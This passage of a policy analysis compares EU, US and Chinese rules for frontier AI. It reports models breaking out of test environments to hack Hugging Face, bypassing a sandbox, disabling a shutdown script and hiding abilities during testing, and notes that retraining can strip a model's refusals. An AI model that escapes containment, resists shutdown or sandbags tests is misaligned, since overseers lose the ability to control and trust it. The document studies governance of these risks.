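The office also opened three channels for complaints and reports. Any person or company can complain about a suspected breach within the office's remit. Firms that build products on a general-purpose model can complain that the model's provider has not met its duties on documentation, copyright or security. People who work with AI providers can report suspected breaches through a confidential whistleblower tool. This tool may matter most for models that never reach customers, because employees would often be the only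 people who know what such a model has done. The office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

### From warnings to a possible investigation

The Commission's tone hardened over the summer. On 31 July, senior officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026). On 11 September, the day the RubyGems incident became public, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not publicly discussed recalls in connection with specific incidents before.

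Companies responded, at least in public. In mid-September the heads of leading laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to do more on safety. OpenAI disclosed further cases of its models acting unexpectedly and announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster. These steps were useful but voluntary, and the reporting framework uses OpenAI's own criteria.

According to the European Commission, the scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Around the same time, the AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), writes that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found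 these insufficient. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) carried a news agency's report of the requests on 12 October, more than eleven weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in.

According to Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. The first question suggests that voluntary disclosure and the reporting duty had together given the Commission an incomplete picture. At least one incident affected the EU, since Cornelißen identifies the wiki as one from Graz, in Austria.

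In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Some headlines in October had prematurely described these requests as an investigation.

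Any formal case would test the Act's exclusion for research and development before release. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment even though they happened during internal research. In October, lawyers doubted that the Act covers such incidents. The exclusion's exception for "testing in real-world conditions" probably won't help the Commission, because the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside the laboratory, and a model's escape from a test is not a deliberate trial.

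The Commission has a stronger argument in OpenAI's case because the exclusion protects a model only until its release, and Sol was already a commercial product. OpenAI could argue that it was testing a special version of Sol, but under the Commission's guidelines that version would probably still count as the same model. The Commission could then ask whether OpenAI had assessed and guarded against the risk that Sol would break out of a test. For the unreleased model, the Commission would need the more contested arguments about internal use. Anthropic's position also depends on whether the Claude models involved were already on the market.

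### Staff and technical capacity

By 6 December, the Commission had not announced any model evaluations under Article 92, restrictions, recalls or fines. The closest thing to an official test was being run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both. ENISA is separate from the AI Office and cannot fine providers under the Act. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos before the AI Office had the power to demand it, so this testing began at least partly by agreement.

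The Commission has gone four months without imposing a penalty, but that alone does not show weakness. It has to give companies time to answer, check what they say, and build a case that would survive in court, and it may face American retaliation if it makes a mistake. A more serious concern is whether the AI Office has enough people to examine frontier models itself.

The evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Virkkunen had earlier told a member of the Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the safety staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The unit is small by either count, though the two staff counts may differ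 because they cover different groups or because staffing changed.

A rough calculation shows how small. Suppose that all 36 people did nothing but test models, in nine teams of four, and that each team took 20 business days to test one model for one risk, the minimum the Code normally expects for an evaluation. If 30 models carried systemic risk, testing each for the Code's four named risks would require 120 evaluations:

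120 evaluations ÷ 9 teams × 20 days ≈ 267 working days

That is more than a working year, and it would leave nobody to read companies' reports, follow up on incidents or answer complaints. Most of the models would be out of date by the end.

The AI Office can limit its testing to the few most capable models, hire outside experts under Article 92, and draw on ENISA and the scientific panel. But the panel's members serve part-time alongside other jobs, and qualified evaluators are scarce.

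The best public comparison for the AI Office is the UK's AI Security Institute, which has a larger budget and can concentrate on testing. The AI Office has to spend part of its money on legal work, copyright and the rest of the Act. But the British institute cannot fine a developer or order a model off the market, and it depends on companies agreeing to give it access.

The AI Office may have enough staff to investigate the incidents of 2026. It needs to establish what OpenAI and Anthropic knew, how they had isolated their models, and when they reported the breaches. Forty specialists, many of them trained in cybersecurity, should be able to do that from documents and logs. Predicting whether the next model will behave the same way is harder, because somebody has to run the model and try to provoke it. The office still relies largely on the developers' own tests for that.

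## What American law asks of frontier developers

Most of the developers whose tests the AI Office relies on are American. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general statute governing how they test, secure or release frontier models, although several bills and drafts were in circulation. Three states have filled part of the gap. California's law is in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. The federal government tests models that companies volunteer, and a few have begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

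A law firm's client alert, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), calls the three state laws "essentially a national framework". That is a fair description of their coverage, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, and New York's law applies to any frontier model that operates even partly in that state. But the laws require much less than Article 55 and the Code of Practice do. A company mainly has to publish a safety policy, follow it and report serious accidents.

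### Which companies the state laws cover

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the developer adds later. Anyone who has trained or started training such a model is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those whose groups had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

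Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, shows how far this threshold is from the European one. The EU presumes that the model carries systemic risk. In California the calculation is:

3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ 10²⁶ = 0.38

Llama reaches only 38% of SB 53's compute threshold, so it is not a frontier model under the law. Meta could have used another 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to fine-tune it, more than one and a half times the compute of the original run, before the law applied.

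The EU can also designate a model based on its capabilities, which SB 53 does not allow. A developer that matched the leading models with one trained on 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have no obligations under SB 53. Legislators acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can adopt them.

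The revenue test also leaves a gap in enforcement. A start-up could raise billions of dollars, sell nothing and train a model well above 10²⁶ FLOP. It would still have to report serious incidents and publish basic information when it released the model. But the attorney general could not fine it under SB 53 for ignoring these duties, because the fines apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that meet the revenue test.

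New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's definitions almost word for word, including both thresholds, and its clause on fines has the same gap.

### What they have to publish and report

Both laws require a large frontier developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" on its website. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased model weights. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outsiders took part in them.

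"Catastrophic risk" is defined narrowly as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user. The definition omits mass manipulation, which signatories of the EU's Code must assess.

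| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of establishing or reasonably believing that it happened |
| Incident with imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule agreed with the state |
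| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Neither law sets a minimum level of safety. The company must describe in its framework how it approaches each topic, but it chooses the approach. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Breaking a promise made in the framework is an offence in itself, and so is making a materially misleading statement about keeping it.

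The first public complaint under SB 53 was about such a promise. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, found the alleged violation especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office replied that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. The law also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since a precise commitment is easier to break.

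New York adds a registration system. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts and pays its share of the costs of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. This resembles a licence, but the act does not let the office refuse a filing because a model is dangerous. The office can write rules and add reporting requirements without new legislation. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports there, has no comparably broad power.

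### Why the July break-in fell outside the law

SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but it did not cover the incident (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called the omission a mistake.

The reason is the law's definition of a "critical safety incident". Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but a break-in at one software platform falls far below the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The remaining category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher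 catastrophic risk. A model that escapes a test and attacks another company might meet part of that description, but its developer could argue in several ways that it does not.

The EU's Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, so on this point the European rules fit the first real case better. New York's law has the same gap as California's because it copied the definition, though New York's new office could close the gap by using its rule-making power to require reports of near misses.

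California reacted quickly. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of SB 1047, a stricter bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). On 18 November his office released what it called next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will decide how much of this survives. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

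### Models that stay inside the company

SB 53 covers internal use more clearly than the AI Act does. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training, whether or not it intends to sell the model. If the hypothetical company with an in-house superintelligent system had trained it in California on more than 10²⁶ FLOP, SB 53 would apply regardless of how recital 97 is read or what counts as placing a model on the market. The company's framework would have to cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk of a model circumventing its overseers, and the company would have to send the state regular summaries of its assessments.

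California could do little with those summaries, because SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to run its own tests, demand the underlying data or order the company to switch the model off. Companies must summarize "any assessment" they make, so officials will learn about a risk only to the extent that the company has examined it. The summaries are also confidential. New York's office may share them with other government bodies, but California's law expressly allows this only for incident reports and reports from employees.

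The public will not see most of the incident reports either. Both states exempt them from their freedom-of-information laws and will instead publish anonymised annual summaries, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York.

### Employees and fines

SB 53 also bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The protection applies to reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over the employee or the problem. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

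The main weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they are limited to "covered" employees, whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility in this way. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may not qualify. "Illusion" is too strong, because SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law intact, including for other employees who report breaches of the act. SB 53 does not protect anyone for going to a journalist.

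The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $40 billion earns $1 million about every 13 minutes, whereas the AI Act's maximum fine is about eleven days' revenue. Fines for several violations could add up to several million dollars, which is still too little to make a developer regret a profitable release. A public lawsuit by the attorney general would hurt a company's reputation more than its finances.

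Illinois went further in July 2026 with the first law to require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law, and the fines match New York's, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The audits can catch a company that ignores its own framework, but a company with an undemanding framework could still pass.

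### Federal policy since January 2025

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters. His AI Action Plan that July called for removing "onerous" regulations that hold back American AI, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

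The administration then moved against state AI laws with an order of 11 December 2025, which created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025), lawyers at Latham & Watkins, expected the order to face legal hurdles. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the administration needs a court or Congress to overturn it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law, but that law concerns discrimination by algorithms, not frontier risks. The threat did not deter Illinois or New York, whose governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

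The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within the Commerce Department, has agreements with major developers to test their models before release. This testing is one part of Biden's policy that survived. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), his administration set it up to mirror the safety institutes in Britain and the EU. The tests concentrate on cyberattacks, biological risks and chemical weapons. Their priorities do not include loss of control, a risk that the EU's Code requires developers to assess.

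In the spring of 2026 the White House considered requiring government approval before a company could deploy a model, but the order that Trump signed on 2 June is voluntary for developers. According to Arnold & Porter (2026), the order gave several agencies 60 days to create classified benchmarks for determining which models count as "covered frontier models", with the National Security Agency (NSA) having the final say. Developers can then offer the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

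The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), some of those involved wanted a mandatory framework. David Sacks, a former White House adviser who still had influence with the president, secured the voluntary version and a shorter testing period.

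Classifying models by benchmark avoids the main problem with compute thresholds, which can miss a capable model that was trained efficiently. But the benchmarks are secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether the threshold is set correctly. The American approach can also give government earlier access than Europe's. If a company agrees, American agencies can have its model for a month before release, whereas the AI Office may receive the company's safety report only on the day of release. The federal government can put pressure on AI companies in other ways, as it did in 2026 by restricting foreign access, but it has no standing safety regime that developers must comply with.

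### Bills before Congress

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft "Great American AI Act". For three years, it would have overridden state laws on model development, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft also covered workforce training, AI literacy and international standards, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* considers its rules on frontier models the most important part for many companies. Obernolte and Trahan reworked these rules over seven weeks and introduced them in July as the FRONTIER Act. According to their announcement on Capitol Releases, the new version overrides less state law and has sharper rules on audits and incident reports.

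The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same compute threshold as California, 10²⁶ operations, but sorts companies by both revenue and spending on AI over three years:

- A **large** developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it follows it.
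- A **very large** developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also submit to assessment by a verification organisation that holds a federal licence.

The licensed organisation would have to judge whether the company keeps catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, which the bill defines as a level that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh. Neither SB 53 nor Article 55 gives an outsider that task. The standard is open to abuse, because a company that expects its model to cure major diseases could use that expectation to justify a considerable chance of disaster, though it would still have to persuade the licensed organisation.

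The bill would also close the gap that the July break-in exposed, because its definition of a critical safety incident includes any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one is hurt. Its provision for updating the thresholds is less well designed. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise them but not lower them, even though more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold.

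A Senate bill drafted in September would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, which cites Reuters. The power to block a model would go well beyond current American law.

In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reported that safety advocates found it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would be very hard to prove for a model that nobody outside the company has used. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, in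 wording that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. Anthropic has supported safety rules more openly than most of its rivals, so its bill helps show how much government control even a sympathetic company will propose for itself.

The main bargaining point in all these proposals is whether the state laws survive. Companies want a single set of rules, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress replaced the state laws with weak federal duties, developers would be less regulated than they are now. Giving up the state laws for the FRONTIER Act would probably be a good trade for safety, mostly because of the act's licensed verifiers, but giving them up for a bill that only copied SB 53 and suspended the states' power to improve on it would not.

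The November elections made a federal law more likely, but what it would contain is still unsettled. Democrats won both houses and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026), and the newsletter Transformer considers strong legislation much more likely than before (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, November 2026). A bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. Sponsors will also have to reintroduce their bills, because any that have not passed expire with the old Congress in early January.

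### Evaluators inside the companies

Until then, much of what outsiders know about unreleased American models comes from access the companies grant. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI wrote in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

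METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) used this access to internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for understating the acceleration. Few regulators could have produced such an estimate, and it concerns the feedback loop that people who expect superintelligence worry about most. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its stated reason was that the evidence could help other developers go faster, which is plausible but which readers cannot check.

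The most important difference between METR's staff and bank examiners is legal authority. A bank examiner has a legal right to be in the bank and works for a regulator that can restrict its business. METR's staff examine Anthropic under a contract with the company, and if Anthropic ended it, no general federal or California law on frontier models would require the company to let them back in.

### Whether the mix suits fast development

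Supporters of the American approach can point out that it changes quickly. Newsom issued his order within two months of the July break-in, and Anthropic gave METR its new access after three. The AI Office, which can legally demand access to a model, had not announced any evaluations by early December. Two organisations can also adjust an agreement between them to a new kind of test in a week, whereas the EU has still not updated its compute threshold.

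They can also argue that modest laws are the ones that pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while those that mirrored industry practice had become law. On this view, states try out rules and Congress can copy the ones that work. Illinois's audits, for example, reappear in the FRONTIER Act. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also leave duties under other laws in place, so they do not shield companies from ordinary lawsuits.

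The same finding supports the critics. A law that mirrors industry practice mainly prevents companies from doing less than they already do, and they can lower that standard by rewriting their frameworks, just as several have already weakened their pledges to pause. Nobody can compel a company to submit a model to CAISI or admit an evaluator, and a developer that has fallen behind or found something alarming has the strongest reasons to refuse. The best evidence from the past year comes from companies that chose to cooperate, so it is weak evidence of how the system would handle a company that refused.

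The critics have the better argument about the most dangerous models. Flexible, voluntary testing is a poor way to stop a company from releasing one, because no general American statute lets anyone outside the company block the release. Such testing is still a good way to learn about models while researchers work out how to test them, and the EU would do well to copy some of it.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator have introduced a bill to slow AI development with "speed limits", according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. State lawmakers also want to place independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports. If that became law, a company could no longer end an auditor's access by cancelling a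 contract.

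## Chinese rules and Chinese models in Europe

A Chinese company may not offer a chatbot to the Chinese public until the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has accepted its safety assessment. Neither the AI Office nor any American agency can hold back a release in this way. But the CAC mainly checks a chatbot's answers, and only for services offered in China. Once a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, a European business can run the model on its own servers the same day, and any protection the public then has comes from EU law.

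### The Chinese rulebook

China has no general AI law. Its regulators write binding rules for particular services and leave the technical detail to standards committees.

| Instrument | Date | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Measures on generative AI services | August 2023 | Yes |
| Measures on labelling AI-generated content | September 2025 | Yes |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Yes, but its AI clause mainly sets tasks for the state |
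| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Policy guidance |
| Rules on AI companions | 2026 | Yes |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | No |
| Export controls on AI technology | Draft of October 2026 | Only a duty to register exports so far |

The new clause in the Cybersecurity Law commits the state to support AI research, training data and computing power, and to strengthen ethics rules, risk monitoring and supervision. *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter issue from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, interprets this as a sign of continued attention from policymakers. The clause imposes few requirements on developers. The much more specific rules on AI companions ban virtual partners for minors and require parental consent for children under 14, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

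Three groups of legal scholars have drafted model AI laws. In August, a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research on broader legislation. An earlier issue, *AI Safety in China #21*, concluded that a general law was still possible but not urgent, and that policymakers preferred small, targeted rules.

### One chatbot from training to approval

China's 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, available in English translation from AGORA, apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes research and development that does not serve the public, so the measures do not apply while a company trains and tests a chatbot privately. But if the company plans to launch the chatbot, it has to collect its data with that in mind, since Article 7 requires lawful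 sources, respect for intellectual property and a legal basis for using personal information.

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the numerical tests in a technical document in February 2024 and later developed the document into a recommended national standard. The company samples each source of data and rejects any source in which more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. People then check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the full training data, and 96% must pass. Keyword filters and classifiers check at least 10% of the data, and 98% must pass.

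Next, the company tests the model's answers. It needs at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. It puts at least 1,000 of these questions to the model, and 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The latter include questions about China's political system and history, so the company cannot pass by blocking all political questions.

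The company sends its assessment to the provincial office of the CAC, along with its user agreement, blocked keywords and test questions. The office reviews these documents, may test the chatbot itself, and passes the case to the national CAC for a decision. Officially this is a "filing", and Article 17 requires it only for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Nearly any public chatbot can do that, and it cannot launch without a filing, so in practice the filing is a licence. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed it. A company that only builds an app on another company's filed model goes through a simpler registration with the local office.

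Once the chatbot is running, the labelling measures apply. The company must add a label that users can see or hear, and a second one in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Social media platforms must check the metadata for this label and mark posts accordingly. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC sanctioned apps in 2026 for labelling violations, including the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI.

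### What the filing leaves out

Loss of control is not among the 31 risks, and the pass mark would make little sense for it. A regulator might tolerate 100 bad answers in 1,000 when the worst outcome is an offensive or politically unwelcome reply, but even one answer that explains how to make a pathogen could be too many.

The measures also do not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. If the hypothetical company with an in-house superintelligent system were Chinese, it would not need a filing for the system, just as it would not need a licence in Europe or California.

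The measures apply less clearly to publishing weights, because they regulate services, and a file on a download site is hard to describe as a service to the Chinese public. A developer that also runs a chat app in China will normally have filed the model for that purpose, but the CAC approved the chatbot with its filters and keyword lists in place. People elsewhere download the model without these and can retrain it. Some of the political training stays in the weights, though in 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions that the original avoided. The same technique can remove a model's refusal to help with cyberattacks.

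### Loss of control in the safety frameworks

Chinese officials address extreme risks mainly in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 writes under the CAC's guidance and has updated every September since 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains the updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without rushing out new binding law.

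The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces how the wording developed. The first version, in 2024, did not rule out that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, in September 2025, added a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence as the start of that scenario and made preventing loss of control a governing principle. In an expert commentary on the CAC's website, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory explained that the principle concerns threats to human survival. Wang called the change a "major leap", according to China Daily.

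*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) treats version 2.0 as a guide to what Chinese technical experts and policy advisers believe, and finds growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

The newest version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), goes further because it draws on real incidents. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, hid their abilities when they noticed a test, and broke out of test environments into real outside systems. It names no company, but the last example matches the July break-in at Hugging Face. The preface warns that AI has begun to show recursive self-improvement, and that humans may be unable to predict or control its speed and direction. People who expect superintelligence fear a similar feedback loop, and the framework addresses it more directly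 than recital 110 of the AI Act does.

The framework also acknowledges that users can strip out an open-weight model's safeguards and that developers cannot repair every copy. Closed models have a different weakness, because outsiders cannot audit their safety rules. The framework recommends legal rules, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, and has a separate annex on managing the risks of agents. But a developer that ignores these recommendations breaks no law, whereas a signatory of the EU's Code must set a limit on the risk of losing control of a model and hold back any model that exceeds it.

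### What Chinese developers have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers before release and be open about the models' limits. The commitments do not specify any capability at which a company has to stop. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had gone further at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, where it joined American and European developers in promising to define intolerable risks and not to deploy a model that exceeded them.

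Chinese companies have published less than the leading American ones about how they would keep such promises. None of the twelve safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored came from China. *AI Safety in China #20* reports that Alibaba has described its alignment methods, adversarial testing and content screening. These descriptions are useful, but they are not a policy on when to withhold a model.

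Chinese developers took some new safety measures in 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, limits on what Moonshot's Kimi will do in offensive hacking, and a new safety department at ByteDance. But Concordia's own tests of frontier models found in May that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, and in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold. Also in August, Britain's AI Security Institute found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had bypassed the sandbox in which it was being tested. Chinese developers therefore have the same containment problem as OpenAI and Anthropic, but have published fewer plans for dealing with it.

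### Two readings of Beijing's priorities

Official statements and documents support the view that China takes extreme AI risk seriously. In July President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". The May guidelines on AI agents list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and recommend that developers be able to detect, block and recover from an agent's misbehaviour. The draft export controls would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code, and the commerce ministry justified this partly as a way to keep AI under human control.

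The other reading starts from the law, which gives companies binding duties on political content, labels, personal data and children, while they get only advice on catastrophic risks. Framework 3.0 names innovation and development as its first priority. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over human-level AI as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, sees even the tighter regulation and slower model releases as part of a decade-long industrial strategy. She says Beijing wants the developing world to run on Chinese technology and wants a leading role in writing the rules.

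In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) shows why one speech by Xi can support both readings. Xi called for open-source sharing, then for "security and controllability". The 2023 measures also give development and security equal emphasis. Webster thinks Beijing insists on both and has not yet decided how to balance them.

The second reading describes current law better, but the first may be a better guide to what comes next, because the CAC could add a test for dangerous capabilities to its existing approval system without waiting for a general AI law. That would give the CAC a power over public releases that the AI Office lacks. The test would still not cover in-house systems, and it would cover published weights only if the CAC extended the filing requirement to them.

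### Chinese models in European companies

Nobody has published a reliable count of European companies that use Chinese models, so the evidence consists of examples. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) reports that Siemens has expanded its work with Alibaba Cloud and is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-design software. Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to DeepSeek-V3. Not every company would save as much, particularly if it had to buy and run its own servers.

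Chinese open models have attractions besides price. A company that hosts one itself can keep its data in Europe, adapt the model, and continue using it if the developer or a foreign government withdraws the service. Alicia García Herrero of the think tank Bruegel, whom Huxiu cites, argued in August that Chinese open models had never been more attractive to Europe, partly because of the American restrictions in June. The best Chinese open models trail the leading American models by a wide margin but scored higher than Mistral's on the October index.

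After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion because American models with tighter restrictions had proved less useful for the forensic work.

Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race* suggests that Beijing wants this kind of spread more than it wants to be first to superintelligence. Hodge (2026) reports in *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* that regulators are uneasy about the spread and worry that some companies take on the risk without knowing it, because software sold as open-source may depend heavily on Chinese models.

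### Supply from Beijing

Hosting a model in Europe protects a company's access to the current version, but not to later ones. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export control list (MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026)). Comments closed on 15 November. Until the revised list takes effect, companies must register before transferring or licensing any of these technologies abroad.

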